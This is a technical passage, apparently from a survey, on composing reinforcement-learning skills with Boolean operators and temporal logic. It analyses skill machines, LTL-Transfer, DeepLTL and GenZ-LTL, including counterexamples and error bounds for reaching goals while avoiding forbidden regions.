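In one example, an agent is in a corridor of nine cells. Cell 2 has a button, cell 3 has a cylinder and cell 9 has both. The agent can move left, move right or stop, and stopping in one of these three cells ends the run. Each move gives a reward of -0.1. Stopping in one of the three cells gives a reward of 2 if the cell satisfies the task and -0.1 if it doesn't.

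The agent starts in cell 4 with ordinary value functions for "reach a button" and "reach a cylinder". To do both at once, it should walk five cells to the right. But as Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out, an ordinary value function gives only the value of the nearest goal, and here the nearest goals are on the left. Moving left is worth 1.8 for the button task and 1.9 for the cylinder task, while moving right is worth 1.6 and 1.7. The agent goes left because the minimum there is 1.8, compared with 1.6 on the right.

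In cell 3, stopping is worth 2 for the cylinder task but −0.1 for the button task. The minimum is −0.1, so the agent moves on to cell 2, where the minimum is 1.8. Stopping in cell 2 is worth −0.1 for the cylinder task, so the agent turns back and keeps moving between the two cells forever. No other way of combining the two numbers would help, because near cell 4 neither value function contains information about cell 9.

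### Goal-oriented value functions

The solution is to learn a separate value for each place where the run could end. A goal-oriented value function Q(s, g, a) gives the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible with g as the intended goal. The rewards are those of the task, except that ending at any goal other than g brings a large penalty. Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) call the same idea a "world value function" in *World Value Functions*.

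The penalty must be large enough that stopping early at the wrong goal is never the better choice. The 2020 paper sets it to at most (r_min − r_max) · D, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards and D is the number of steps between the two states furthest apart. In the corridor this gives −2.1 × 8, or −16.8.

To learn the function, the agent keeps a list of the terminal states it has seen. After each step it updates its estimates for every goal on the list, much as CRM updates every state of a reward machine. When it acts, it takes the action with the highest value for any goal.

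Given such functions for tasks A and B, the formulas for combining them are short:

- A or B: max{Q_A(s, g, a), Q_B(s, g, a)}
- A and B: min{Q_A(s, g, a), Q_B(s, g, a)}
- not A: (Q_MAX(s, g, a) + Q_MIN(s, g, a)) − Q_A(s, g, a)

Q_MAX belongs to the task in which every goal earns the higher final reward, and Q_MIN to the task in which every goal earns the lower one. The table gives the values in cell 4 of the corridor, assuming the agent takes the best action towards each goal.

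| Intended goal | Button | Cylinder | Button and cylinder | Button or cylinder | Not button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Cell 3 | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Cell 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

For "button and cylinder", cell 9 now has the highest value, 1.5, so the agent turns right. For "not button", it goes to cell 3. It would also go there if it started in cell 1, walking over the button in cell 2.

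The three operators can combine K base tasks into up to 2^(2^K) different tasks. In a grid of four rooms with a goal in each, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks: reaching either top room and reaching either left room. The agent could then perform all 16 possible tasks optimally, including "top or left, but not both". However, a goal-oriented value function takes more samples to learn than an ordinary one.

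### Which results need a deterministic environment

The 2020 proofs make four assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, including the states where a run can end.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Tasks differ only in their rewards at goal states.
- Each goal has one of two possible final rewards, one for goals that the task wants and one for the rest.

The tasks themselves form a Boolean algebra, which means "and", "or" and "not" obey the usual laws of logic. The proof involves only rewards, so the result also holds in random environments.

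The proofs about value functions do use determinism, because they rely on the best policy for an intended goal g always reaching g if g is reachable. The best route to g is then the same in every task. The value of aiming at g is the sum of the rewards along that route plus the final reward, so the operators only have to act on the final reward. When transitions are random, an agent aiming at g may end up somewhere else, so the argument no longer holds.

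The three formulas still give the correct goal-oriented values, but the argument is different. A task affects the value of aiming at g only through its reward at g, since ending at any other goal brings the same penalty in every task. That reward has two possible values, so the values for g must match either those in Q_MAX or those in Q_MIN. Taking the maximum gives the Q_MAX values if either task has the higher reward at g, and taking the minimum gives them only if both do. The formula for "not" swaps the Q_MAX and Q_MIN values. This argument holds whether or not transitions are random.

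In the last step, the agent takes the highest value over all goals as the value of the task. This requires a deterministic environment, because in a random one the result can be badly wrong.

### A counterexample for "A or B"

Suppose the task is "A or B", success gives a reward of 1, and the agent has two actions. Action 1 reaches A or B with probability 0.5 each, so it always satisfies the task. Action 2 reaches A with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches a dead end with no reward.

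An agent that aims at A values action 1 at 0.5 if there is no penalty for ending in B, and at 0 if the penalty is −1. An agent that aims at B gives action 1 the same values. Action 2 is worth 0.6 to an agent that aims at A, so the combined skill picks it and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, when action 1 would have succeeded every time. If the dead end also counts as a wrong goal, with a penalty of −1, action 2 is still worth more, at 0.2 compared with 0 for action 1. The proofs for the deterministic case need a large penalty, but here a larger penalty makes action 1 look even worse.

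Perfect learning would not help, since all the values in this example are already exact. Each value covers only one goal, and the maximum takes the largest value instead of adding them together. The loss can grow with the number of goals. Suppose there are ten acceptable goals and no penalty, and an action reaches each goal with probability 0.1. The action always succeeds, but the maximum gives it a value of only 0.1, so the agent would prefer an action that reaches a single goal 11 per cent of the time and otherwise fails.

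The combined value is still useful as a lower bound. A policy that aims at A satisfies "A or B" at least as often as it reaches A. If the agent instead switches during a run to whichever goal has the highest value, its expected return is never below that of the best single-goal policy. This is an instance of generalised policy improvement, a known result that Nangue Tasse and colleagues identify with the step of maximising over goals. The satisfaction probability is therefore at least the combined value if the skills are exact, success earns 1, no other reward is positive and the discount factor is below 1. In the counterexample this bound is 0.6, which is correct but well below what the agent could achieve.

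Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, give a more general counterexample. Their environment has one action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action leads to a random member of its set, and actions with larger sets carry smaller penalties. If the agent wants A or B, the action for {A, B} returns 0.875, the action for {A} alone returns 0.5 and the action for {A, B, C} returns about 0.61. For every set of wanted goals, the only optimal action is the one for exactly that set. With ten goals, there are 1,023 different optimal actions. They conclude that no method can always find the best action by taking a maximum over a small number of value functions.

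In their example, combining skills lowers the return but not the satisfaction probability. An agent that maximises over single goals would choose the action for {A} or the one for {B}, so it would always succeed but get a lower return than it could. In the two-action example above, such an agent also has a lower satisfaction probability.

Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, claims that zero-shot composition holds for goal-reaching tasks with "potentially stochastic dynamics". This claim is compatible with the counterexamples if it refers to goal-oriented value functions, which do combine exactly. It would be false if it meant that the resulting policy is always optimal. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, an earlier paper from the same group, gives bounds on how well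 a combined policy performs on a new task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe its result for random environments as a guarantee of bounded near-optimality rather than exact optimality.

Another extension covers tasks whose rewards can make goals more or less desirable, instead of simply wanted or unwanted. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) handles these tasks by replacing the Boolean algebra with a lattice, a more general structure.

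### How learning errors pass through the operators

Suppose each learned value function, including Q_MAX and Q_MIN, is within e of the correct value for every state, goal and action. If two numbers each change by at most e, their maximum and minimum also change by at most e. So "and" and "or" keep the error within e however many skills they combine.

"Not" can triple the error, because its formula uses three learned functions. In the worst case, Q_MAX and Q_MIN are both too high by e and Q_A is too low by e, so the result is too high by 3e. With e = 0.1, the value of 1.9 for cell 3 in the "not button" column could come out as 2.2, which is higher than the total reward possible in any run.

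It might seem that nested "nots" would make this worse. The formula for "not" adds up to 2e to whatever error is already there, which suggests a bound of 5e for "not (A and not B)". In fact the error stays within 3e for any formula. If S is the learned sum Q_MAX + Q_MIN, then

S − min{x, y} = max{S − x, S − y} and S − (S − x) = x

These identities hold even if S is wrong. They let us move every "not" inwards until it applies to a base task, without changing the computed values. For example, "not (A and not B)" gives the same numbers as "(not A) or B". Each base task then has an error of at most 3e, and the maxima and minima don't increase it.

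Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof avoid the subtraction. Their method works out which goals belong to the combined task, then copies the values for those goals from Q_MAX and the values for all other goals from Q_MIN. The error therefore never exceeds e. The agent also needs to learn only two value functions for any number of goals, whereas the original method uses six for 16 goals.

An error in the values matters only if it changes which action the agent takes. If every value is within e of the truth, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by at most 2e at each step. In the corridor, the smallest mistake is to waste one step, a loss of 0.1. The "button and cylinder" skill therefore stays optimal as long as e is below 0.05, and the "not button" skill as long as e is below about 0.017. Over a long task, the losses can add up to 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2,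 which is too loose to be useful if the whole task is worth 1.

These bounds limit how far the learned combination can be from the exact one. In a deterministic environment that meets the other assumptions, the exact combination is optimal, so the bounds also limit the distance from the optimum. They don't limit that distance in a random environment. In the two-action example, e is zero, but the agent still fails 40 per cent of the time.

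### Tests with random transitions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method with their assumptions relaxed. In the four rooms, they made the agent sometimes slip in an unintended direction, and at the same time gave it extra rewards for being near goals and let the tasks end in different states. Over 100,000 episodes with random starting positions, the combined policies were optimal or very close to it. The method also worked in a video game with image observations, where an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could then collect blue squares. The researchers expected neural network errors to matter far more than violations of the assumptions.

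Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof got less favourable results in their 2026 experiments. They used grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals and slip probabilities from 0 to 0.5, and retrained the value functions for each slip probability. The original method and their own method were both close to optimal at low slip probabilities. Both fell below the optimum as slipping became more common, and the original method fell faster.

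Most of the difference seems to come from "not". With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, the original method's average return was 0.51 below the new method's on tasks where "not" applied to 20 to 40 per cent of the formula's terms, and 1.34 below it where "not" applied to 60 to 80 per cent. These gaps are large, since reaching a goal earns 2. At a slip probability of 0.1, the gaps were all below 0.04. The two methods would give identical values if learning were perfect, so the gap between them must come from learning errors. The remaining distance from the optimum could come from learning errors, the maximum over goals, or both.

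The gap disappeared in the video game with neural networks, where both methods stayed below the optimum at every slip probability. Only one of the five video game tasks used "not", so this was a weak test of how errors build up. Learning more than two value functions did not improve final performance in the video game or Safety Gym, although the Safety Gym result comes from only two training runs.

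None of the grid experiments tests the kind of failure in the "A or B" counterexample, which depends on a single action that can end the run in several different places, such as a push that might send a ball into either of two pockets. In both sets of grid experiments, slips affect movement but not the action of stopping at a goal. An agent that slips loses time but can try again, so it never ends a run at the wrong goal by accident.

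## Skill machines: choosing a combined skill at each stage of a task

The avoidance clause applies in both stages of the robot's task, so the robot first needs a skill for reaching a button without entering blue, and then one for reaching a cylinder without entering blue. It has learned neither skill. There are far too many such cases for a designer to train a separate skill for each. Nangue Tasse and colleagues count 2^(2^n) Boolean conditions over n propositions, and a stage can pair any condition to reach with any condition to maintain. With three propositions, that makes 256 × 256, or 65,536, possible stages.

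A skill machine builds the skill for each stage from a small set of skill primitives. The robot needs one primitive each for "button", "cylinder" and "blue", and a fourth for a constraint on blue.

### Keeping a record of broken constraints

The Boolean operators can't express a condition on the route, so skill primitives include the route in the description of the end point. A primitive's state consists of the environment state and a list of broken constraints. After each step, the agent compares the new labels with the old ones. If "blue" has changed, the agent adds "blue-changed" to the list, where it stays for the rest of the run.

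The agent also has an action for stopping. The goal it reaches is the set of propositions that are true where it stops, together with the entries on the list. Three runs that end at a button can therefore reach three different goals.

| Run | Goal |
|---|---|
| Goes around the blue regions to a button | button |
| Goes through a blue region and out again, then to a button | button, blue-changed |
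| Stops on the step that takes it to a button inside a blue region | button, blue |

Only the first run is acceptable, and the expression that picks it out is

button ∧ ¬blue ∧ ¬blue-changed

Both "nots" are necessary. The list covers only the steps before the last one, so without "¬blue" the third run would count as a success.

A primitive gives a reward of 1 for stopping where its proposition or list entry is part of the goal, and 0 for stopping anywhere else. All primitives share the same states, actions and transitions, as the Boolean operators require. The product MDPs of two tasks usually don't share these, because each task has its own automaton, so an agent can't combine value functions it learned on them.

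Leaving a blue region also counts as a change. This doesn't affect the running example, where the robot starts outside blue and must stay outside. But if a stage begins inside a blue region and requires the robot to get out and stay out, leaving adds the entry for blue to the list, so a later forbidden visit adds nothing new.

The number of possible goals doubles with every proposition or constraint. The robot's three propositions and one constraint allow 16 goals, while 20 propositions with a constraint on each would allow about a trillion. An agent needs to learn values only for the goals it can reach, but it still has to list them. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out that this approach assumes the set of goals is compact, known in advance and possible to enumerate. Their method learns the labels and some basic value functions from a fixed set of labelled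 runs. It needs no list of goals, but it has to train on each new task.

### Choosing a skill for each stage

As in reward shaping, the planner computes a value for each transition by running value iteration on the reward machine alone, as if the agent could choose any transition. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for finishing, the values for the running example are as follows.

| Stage | Transition | Value |
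|---|---|---|
| Start | Reach a button outside blue | 0.9 |
| Start | Stay in Start | 0.81 |
| Start | Enter blue | 0 |
| Halfway | Reach a cylinder outside blue | 1 |
| Halfway | Stay in Halfway | 0.9 |
| Halfway | Enter blue | 0 |

In each stage, the planner aims for the transition with the highest value and forbids every transition with value 0, after which no continuation can lead to acceptance. In Start, the target is "button ∧ ¬blue" and the forbidden condition is "blue". The planner turns the forbidden condition into a constraint on the route, which gives the expression above. It does the same for Halfway, with "cylinder" in place of "button".

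In Start, the robot combines its primitives according to the expression for that stage, takes the highest value over all goals, and picks the best action. When the labels move the machine to Halfway, the robot switches to the other combination. It never uses the stopping action during the task, because the machine's transitions already mark the end of each stage. Planning takes very little time because the machine has only a few states, and the robot does no further learning.

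Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the resulting policy as recursively optimal, meaning that each skill is optimal for its own stage but the sequence may not be optimal for the whole task. HRM has the same weakness. In the earlier example with two buttons, a skill machine would also send the robot to the nearer one.

The planner can also choose the wrong stages, because it counts transitions rather than distance. If the robot can complete the task either by pressing a button and then reaching a cylinder, or by going to a charging dock, the planner chooses the dock. The dock takes one transition and has a value of 1, while the other route takes two and has a value of 0.9. The planner makes this choice even if the dock is 500 steps away and the button and cylinder are both close by. It also doesn't account for how reliable each skill is, unlike planners that use measured success probabilities.

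### What the two theorems guarantee

The first result, Theorem 3.3, is that every task given by a reward machine has a skill machine in which the optimal action always has the highest value for the current stage.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because it allows ties. In the example with two buttons, the optimal policy goes to the farther one. Both buttons have the same label, so no Boolean combination can single out the farther one. The theorem still holds because the combination "button and not button" is worth 0 whatever the robot does, so every action, including the optimal one, has the highest value. A robot that followed this skill would have no reason to prefer the optimal action to any other.

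Theorem 3.4 is more useful, because it covers the machine that the planner builds. It states that a robot following this machine reaches acceptance, under three conditions:

- The skill primitives are exact.
- The robot can achieve every expression on the reward machine's transitions from every state of the environment.
- Transitions are deterministic, which the paper assumes throughout.

When these conditions are enough, the guarantee is of the strongest kind, since every run satisfies the specification.

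The second condition is hard to meet because "achieve" has to mean achieving the expression without breaking the stage's constraints. If a blue moat surrounds every button, the robot can reach a button from anywhere but never safely. Every action then has value 0, so the values don't keep the robot out of the moat. "Every state" is also a strong requirement for a robot with momentum. If the robot is sliding at full speed towards a blue region one step away, no skill can keep it out.

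The three conditions also don't guarantee that the robot completes the task. In the task F(button ∧ (¬mat U cylinder)), the robot must go from a button to a cylinder without crossing a red mat. Crossing the mat isn't a permanent failure, because the robot can go back to the button and try again. The machine therefore has a transition from Halfway back to Start, with value 0.81. Because this value is more than 0, the planner doesn't forbid the transition. If there is only one button and the shortest route to the cylinder crosses the mat, the robot keeps crossing the mat and returning to the button forever, even if a slightly longer route avoids the mat. This happens even though the primitives are exact, every transition is achievable and nothing is random. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that every transition out of a stage leads either closer to acceptance or to permanent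 failure. The running example meets this condition.

In their conclusion, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that the policy is guaranteed to follow the specification, and that this provides assurances of safety for agents in the real world. The guarantee holds when its conditions are met, but in the real world they generally aren't. The paper's own agents in its two harder domains use neural networks, so their primitives are not exact. People can still inspect a real-world agent's plan by reading which combination of skills the machine assigns to each stage and checking it against the formula, but this doesn't establish that the robot will carry out the plan.

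Even exact primitives can fail without determinism, because discounting can again make the robot choose a quick, risky route past a blue region over a slow, safe one.

### Avoidance and arrival under value errors

Inexact values interfere much more with reaching the goal than with obeying the safety constraint. Consider a robot in a deterministic corridor, 10 steps from a button, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a discount factor of 0.99. The robot can step forward, back, or sideways into a blue region that the constraint forbids. A step forward leaves 9 steps to go, so its value is 0.99⁹, or 0.914. A step back leaves 11, so its value is 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. A step into blue has a value of 0 because no later action can repair the broken constraint.

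Learning errors can push the robot into blue only if they close the gap of 0.914. If each value is off by at most e, then e must be at least 0.457 for this to happen, which is almost half the full range. The gap between forward and back is only about 0.018, so an error of 0.01 in each value is enough to reverse their order. For example, the learned values might be 0.904 for the step forward and 0.905 for the step back, and the robot would step back.

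One wrong step does little harm by itself, but the robot can get stuck repeating it. If the values 11 steps from the button are accurate, the robot steps forward again and returns to the state where it makes the mistake. Because the environment is deterministic and the policy is fixed, the robot then makes the same mistake again. It moves back and forth between two places and never reaches the button. It obeys G ¬blue on every step, but its satisfaction probability is 0.

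At every distance, the error margin for avoiding blue is about 50 times the margin for making progress, and both shrink as the robot gets farther from the button. The values of moving forward and back differ by about 0.02 right next to the button, and by only 0.007 at 100 steps. At 300 steps, the best action is worth only 0.05, so an error of 0.025 is enough to send the robot into blue. These limits apply to the combined skill. Since "not" can triple the errors of the functions it uses, the primitives may have to be accurate to about 0.003.

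Changing the discount factor doesn't remove the problem. With 0.9 instead of 0.99, the gap between forward and back at 10 steps grows to 0.074, but at 100 steps it is about 0.000006. Random slips might knock the robot out of its loop, but they might also knock it into blue.

The large margin for avoidance is less reassuring in a continuous arena. The true value of an action drops suddenly, from 0.914 to 0 in this example, at the point where the action would just take the robot into blue. An ordinary neural network's output changes continuously, so somewhere near that point its error must be at least half the drop, which is the whole margin. A robot with a good network would therefore avoid driving through the middle of a blue region, but it might still clip a corner.

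### The original experiments

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested skill machines in three domains. The first was the office grid used by Toro Icarte and colleagues, with 11 primitives made up of ten propositions and a constraint on stepping on decorations. Pretraining took 100,000 steps. The four tasks were to deliver coffee, to patrol four rooms, to deliver both coffee and mail, and to complete a long sequence of deliveries and then a patrol. Each task had to be done without breaking a decoration.

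In results averaged over 60 runs, skill machines performed close to optimally with no training on the tasks themselves, which CRM and HRM had to learn from experience. The comparison mainly shows the benefit of reusing skills. Pretraining is extra training if a robot has only one task, but the same 100,000 steps serve every task if it will get many.

The few-shot variant is for when a near-optimal policy isn't good enough. The agent trains a new Q-function on the product MDP with an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning. While exploring, it weights the values from the new Q-function and the skill machine, then acts on whichever is higher. Early in training, most actions come from the skill machine, so the agent reaches its first rewards much sooner than it would by acting randomly. As the new Q-function's values grow, more of the actions come from it instead.

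The usual convergence result for tabular Q-learning still applies, so the agent can learn to go to the farther button. It can also escape a loop like the one in the corridor, because exploration includes random actions. Those actions may take it into blue regions during training, so this variant suits simulators better than physical robots.

The second domain, Moving Targets, is a video game in which the agent sees images and collects objects. The researchers attributed the agent's occasional failures on the two hardest tasks to small flaws in the learned skills that compound over a long task. That fits the corridor example, where a tiny error stops the robot from arriving. But they reported average returns, which combine all kinds of failure, so the results don't show how often the agent broke a constraint and how often it just didn't finish.

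For Safety Gym, the domain of the running example, the paper shows routes that the robot took on six tasks. The routes look right, but the paper gives no success rates. The original experiments therefore do not measure the probability that a continuous-control robot satisfies a task with an avoidance clause, which is where a safety assurance would matter most.

### Replications and newer methods

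Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof ran skill machines again in 2026, in the office grid and in Safety Gym, and measured how often the agent satisfied the specification. In the office grid, they trained the skills three times and tested the agent on each task for 50 episodes at regular points in training. Success rates converged to 1 on all four tasks, but returns on the patrol and on the longest task collapsed suddenly at times during training. A small change in the values could cause these collapses by opening or closing a loop, but the experiment doesn't show what caused them.

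In Safety Gym, each value function trained for two million steps, and each task had 500 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Success rates rose during training. These results are better evidence than example routes, but they come from only two training runs, and the researchers didn't report violations separately from other failures.

They also found that their method of copying values from Q_MAX and Q_MIN lets skill machines perform equally well with less computing time. The published version already learns only these two functions, but it derives the primitives from them and then combines the primitives with maxima, minima and sums.

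Much of the newer work trains a single policy that takes the task, or the current part of it, as an input, instead of combining value functions by arithmetic. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which handles a formula as a series of reach-avoid tasks, and compares it with four earlier methods. On three of the formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 51 to 96 per cent for the earlier methods, and its violation rate rounded to zero.

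This comparison counts violations separately, so it can show how agents fail. In 11 of the 15 combinations of method and formula, runs that neither succeeded nor broke a constraint outnumbered violations. For example, DeepLTL, one of the older methods, succeeded in 81 per cent of runs on the third formula, violated it in 1 per cent and didn't finish in the other 18 per cent. Violations were more common than unfinished runs in three combinations, and in the remaining one GenZ-LTL had no failures. These agents don't use goal-oriented value functions, so the figures support the corridor example only indirectly, but they show the same tendency for agents to avoid violations more reliably than they reach their goals.

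That comparison of five methods does not include skill machines, and neither does the one in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026). Neither therefore shows how skill machines would perform against the newer methods on the same tasks. The 2026 paper tests another method, StructLTL, against GenZ-LTL, DeepLTL and the older LTL2Action. Its tasks include moving crates around a warehouse, and some require the agent to repeat a behaviour indefinitely.

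## Reusing skills when a new task forbids something new

A skill for reaching a button may take the robot through a blue region if nothing forbade this during training, so the robot can't safely reuse the skill in a task that forbids blue regions. Skill primitives avoid this problem by recording which constraints are broken, but only for constraints the designer chose before training.

Another approach is to store each skill with the conditions it respects and reuse it only where those conditions are strict enough. The agent can then refuse a task when no skill fits. It is also possible to train a single policy that takes the current target and the things to avoid as inputs, so that a new prohibition only changes the input. However, such a policy produces an action for any input, including inputs it handles badly.

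### Matching stored skills to a new task

In *LTL-Transfer* (2024), Liu, Shah and colleagues attach conditions to the skills they store. Their agent trains on a set of tasks and learns one policy for each state of each task's automaton. A policy can leave its automaton state in several ways, depending on where the robot starts, so the researchers split it into one skill for each way out.

Each skill has two conditions. The running condition is the formula that keeps the automaton in its current state, so it holds at every step until the skill ends. The finishing condition is the formula on the transition the skill should cause. The agent also stores an estimate of how likely the skill is to cause that transition from each starting state. In a grid, it gets these estimates by running the policy several times from every cell.

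To reuse a skill, the agent compares these conditions with the automaton of the new task. The stricter rule, called Constrained matching, has two requirements:

- Every label that satisfies the running condition must keep the new task in its current state.
- Every label that satisfies the finishing condition must cause the transition that the new task needs.

The looser rule, Relaxed matching, replaces "every" with "some" in both requirements. But it also requires that no label that the running or finishing condition allows may cause a permanent failure, and that no label that the finishing condition allows may leave the task in its current state.

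In the running example, the automaton stays in Start on ¬button ∧ ¬blue, moves to Halfway on button ∧ ¬blue and fails on blue. The table compares these conditions with three skills for reaching a button.

| Training task | Running condition | Finishing condition | Usable in Start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F button | ¬button | button | No, it may cross blue on the way |
| ¬blue U button | ¬button ∧ ¬blue | button | No, it may end at a button inside blue |
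| ¬blue U (button ∧ ¬blue) | ¬button ∧ ¬blue | button ∧ ¬blue | Yes |

Both rules give the same answers here. The second skill would be safe in an arena where no button is inside a blue region, but the rules compare only formulas and ignore the layout.

The rules differ when a task can advance in more than one way. Suppose the robot must visit a button and a cylinder in either order and never enter blue. The third skill may pass a cylinder on its way to the button. Constrained matching rejects this skill because touching the cylinder would move the automaton out of its current state. Relaxed matching accepts it because touching the cylinder doesn't cause failure and only completes the other half of the task first. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues checked constrained matching by comparing formulas as text, which is fast but can miss a skill whose conditions are stricter than the task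 requires rather than identical to the task's own.

The agent then removes every transition that no skill matches and lists the remaining paths to acceptance. It collects the skills that match the first step of any path and runs the one most likely to succeed. If that skill ends without changing the automaton's state, the agent discards it and tries the next. If no path remains, or the skills run out, the agent stops and reports failure. A robot that had stored only the first skill in the table would report failure without running any skill.

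Liu and colleagues state that the algorithm is sound but don't give a proof. The matching rules alone are not enough to prove it, because they check only the transition that a skill should cause, and the skill may cause a different one. If the third skill reaches a button from a given cell 90 per cent of the time, it could enter blue in the other 10 per cent, and its conditions would still match. The published pseudocode picks the skill with the highest success probability but sets no minimum. Matching can therefore establish at most that a violation during a skill is no more likely than the skill's failure to cause its intended transition.

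### How well matching worked

Liu and colleagues tested the method in four 19 × 19 grids with nine types of object. Every task asked the agent to visit a set of objects, sometimes in a required order. The tasks fell into five groups:

- Hard tasks forbid visiting one object before another, as in ¬b U a.
- Soft tasks allow an early visit to b as long as the agent visits b again after a.
- Strictly soft tasks are similar, but the visit to b must come at a later step than the visit to a.
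- Tasks with no order only list objects to visit.
- Mixed tasks combine the three kinds of ordering.

After training on 50 mixed tasks, the agent attempted 100 new tasks from each group. With Relaxed matching, it completed over 90 per cent of the hardest group, over 95 per cent of the mixed tasks and all 300 tasks in the three easiest groups. With Constrained matching, it completed significantly fewer. Constrained matching usually failed because no complete path had matching skills, while Relaxed matching usually failed because the agent ran out of skills partway through a task.

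The agent never violated a specification, but only the hard and mixed tasks provide evidence on safety. The 300 easy tasks cannot be violated because their automata have no failure state. On the hard and mixed tasks, LTL2Action, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues ran for comparison, violated specifications about as often as a random policy. It had trained on the same 50 formulas, though it normally draws a new random formula for each training episode, so this comparison mainly shows how much each method can learn from a few tasks.

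The test also used the same maps as training. In a deterministic grid, one trial run from each cell shows exactly what a policy that never randomises will do there, so the agent had effectively tried every skill from every starting point before the test. It could not do this in a continuous arena, where Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from samples.

They also made the agent's moves unreliable by raising the probability of slipping from 0 to 0.4. Success fell by only about 3 per cent. They reported nothing else for this test, so the results don't show whether slips pushed the agent into forbidden cells.

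The final test used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 31 cells. After learning from 20 tasks, the robot completed all 50 new ones it was given, such as fetching a book and then a bottle of juice. About a third of the new tasks had an ordering constraint that the robot could break, and none had a clause like G ¬blue that applies throughout the task. The learned skills chose only which cell to move to next, while existing software handled walking and grasping. The demonstration therefore tests the choice and ordering of skills, but not whether a learned controller can keep a moving robot out of a forbidden region.

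### Giving the policy the task as an input

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) gives the policy the formula itself. A neural network takes the formula's syntax tree as input, and the agent rewrites the formula as events happen. For example, when our robot touches a button, F(button ∧ X F cylinder) ∧ G ¬blue becomes F cylinder ∧ G ¬blue. The policy's input therefore always describes what remains of the task, including the avoidance clause. The drawbacks are that the policy must learn what formulas mean as well as how to move, and that it can handle only tasks that a finite run can complete.

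Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, give the policy a plan taken from the automaton instead. They use a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite runs and accepts those that visit an accepting state infinitely often. It can therefore represent endless patrols as well as tasks with an end. A search lists every path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of stages, and each stage has a set of labels to reach and a set of labels to avoid. For our robot there is one path:

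1. Reach a button outside blue, avoiding blue.
2. Reach a cylinder outside blue, avoiding blue.
3. Stay out of blue, repeated forever.

One network encodes each set of labels so that their order doesn't matter, and another reads the stages from last to first, ending with the most urgent. Training doesn't need formulas, since each episode uses a random sequence of stages. These sequences are short at first. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for touching something it should avoid and 0 otherwise.

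Given a new formula, the agent estimates the value of every available path and follows the best one. If the task is to reach a green or a yellow zone without entering blue, and the green zone lies behind a blue one, the agent should choose yellow. Jackermeier and Abate tested this situation with 500 runs per method. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 per cent of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2 per cent, and GCRL-LTL in only 9.2 per cent, because GCRL-LTL chooses a route without considering the avoidance clause and then has to follow that route.

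By default, each stage would avoid every label that leads off the chosen path, even one that leads to another valid path. Jackermeier and Abate found this too restrictive, so their agent avoids such a label only if it would reduce the estimated value by at least 0.4.

DeepLTL has no procedure for giving up on a target that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent can satisfy a formula by reaching either a magenta zone or a place that is both blue and green. If no blue and green zones overlap, the agent may keep looking for an overlap until time runs out.

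### One stage at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (NeurIPS 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current stage of the task, as one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. The set to avoid contains only labels that lead off every accepting path, so an event that moves the task onto another valid path doesn't count as a violation.

The policy's inputs do not need to identify the objects. Suppose our robot has sensors that measure the distance to the nearest button, cylinder and blue region in each direction. In the first stage, GenZ-LTL gives the policy the button distances as "reach" and the blue distances as "avoid". If a new task also forbids cylinders, the "avoid" reading in each direction becomes the smaller of the distances to blue and to a cylinder. For example, if blue is 3 metres away and a cylinder is 2, the reading is 2. The policy has already learned to handle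 such a reading, even if no training task forbade cylinders.

This method is the most direct solution to new prohibitions, and it worked in simulation. In tasks with three stages, each with its own avoidance set, success fell from 96 to 93 per cent when the number of colours rose from four to ten, including colours the policy had never encountered. Violations stayed at 2 or 3 per cent. The method requires the same kind of sensor reading for every proposition, so it could not handle a new speed limit, because speed can't be expressed as a distance to a region.

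If the agent doesn't reach its target within a time limit, it marks the target as unreachable and tries the next best one. The limit is somewhat longer than the longest time any target took at the end of training. The agent must avoid the same set during the failed attempt, so the safety requirement still holds. If no targets remain, the agent reports failure. This doesn't prove that the task is impossible, since an earlier choice may have blocked a route that would have worked.

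Suppose the robot may cross a red mat until it touches a button, but must then avoid the mat until it reaches a cylinder. The nearest button stands on a patch of floor surrounded by the mat. An agent given only the current stage goes there and traps itself. DeepLTL's policy is also given the next stage, so it can in principle learn to choose another button.

Looking further ahead also shortened DeepLTL's routes on the simpler tasks in ZoneEnv, an arena with coloured zones much like our robot's. Its successful runs averaged 220 steps, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL. On tasks with more stages, DeepLTL's successful runs were longer, averaging 505 steps compared with 409 for GenZ-LTL. The GenZ-LTL paper attributes this to DeepLTL's training, which used sequences of at most two stages in this arena, so longer sequences were unfamiliar.

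### Avoidance as a separate constraint

Like any fixed penalty, DeepLTL's penalty of −1 has the weakness that it lets successes offset violations. If we ignore discounting, a path that succeeds 75 per cent of the time and otherwise enters blue is worth 0.5, the same as one that succeeds half the time and otherwise times out safely.

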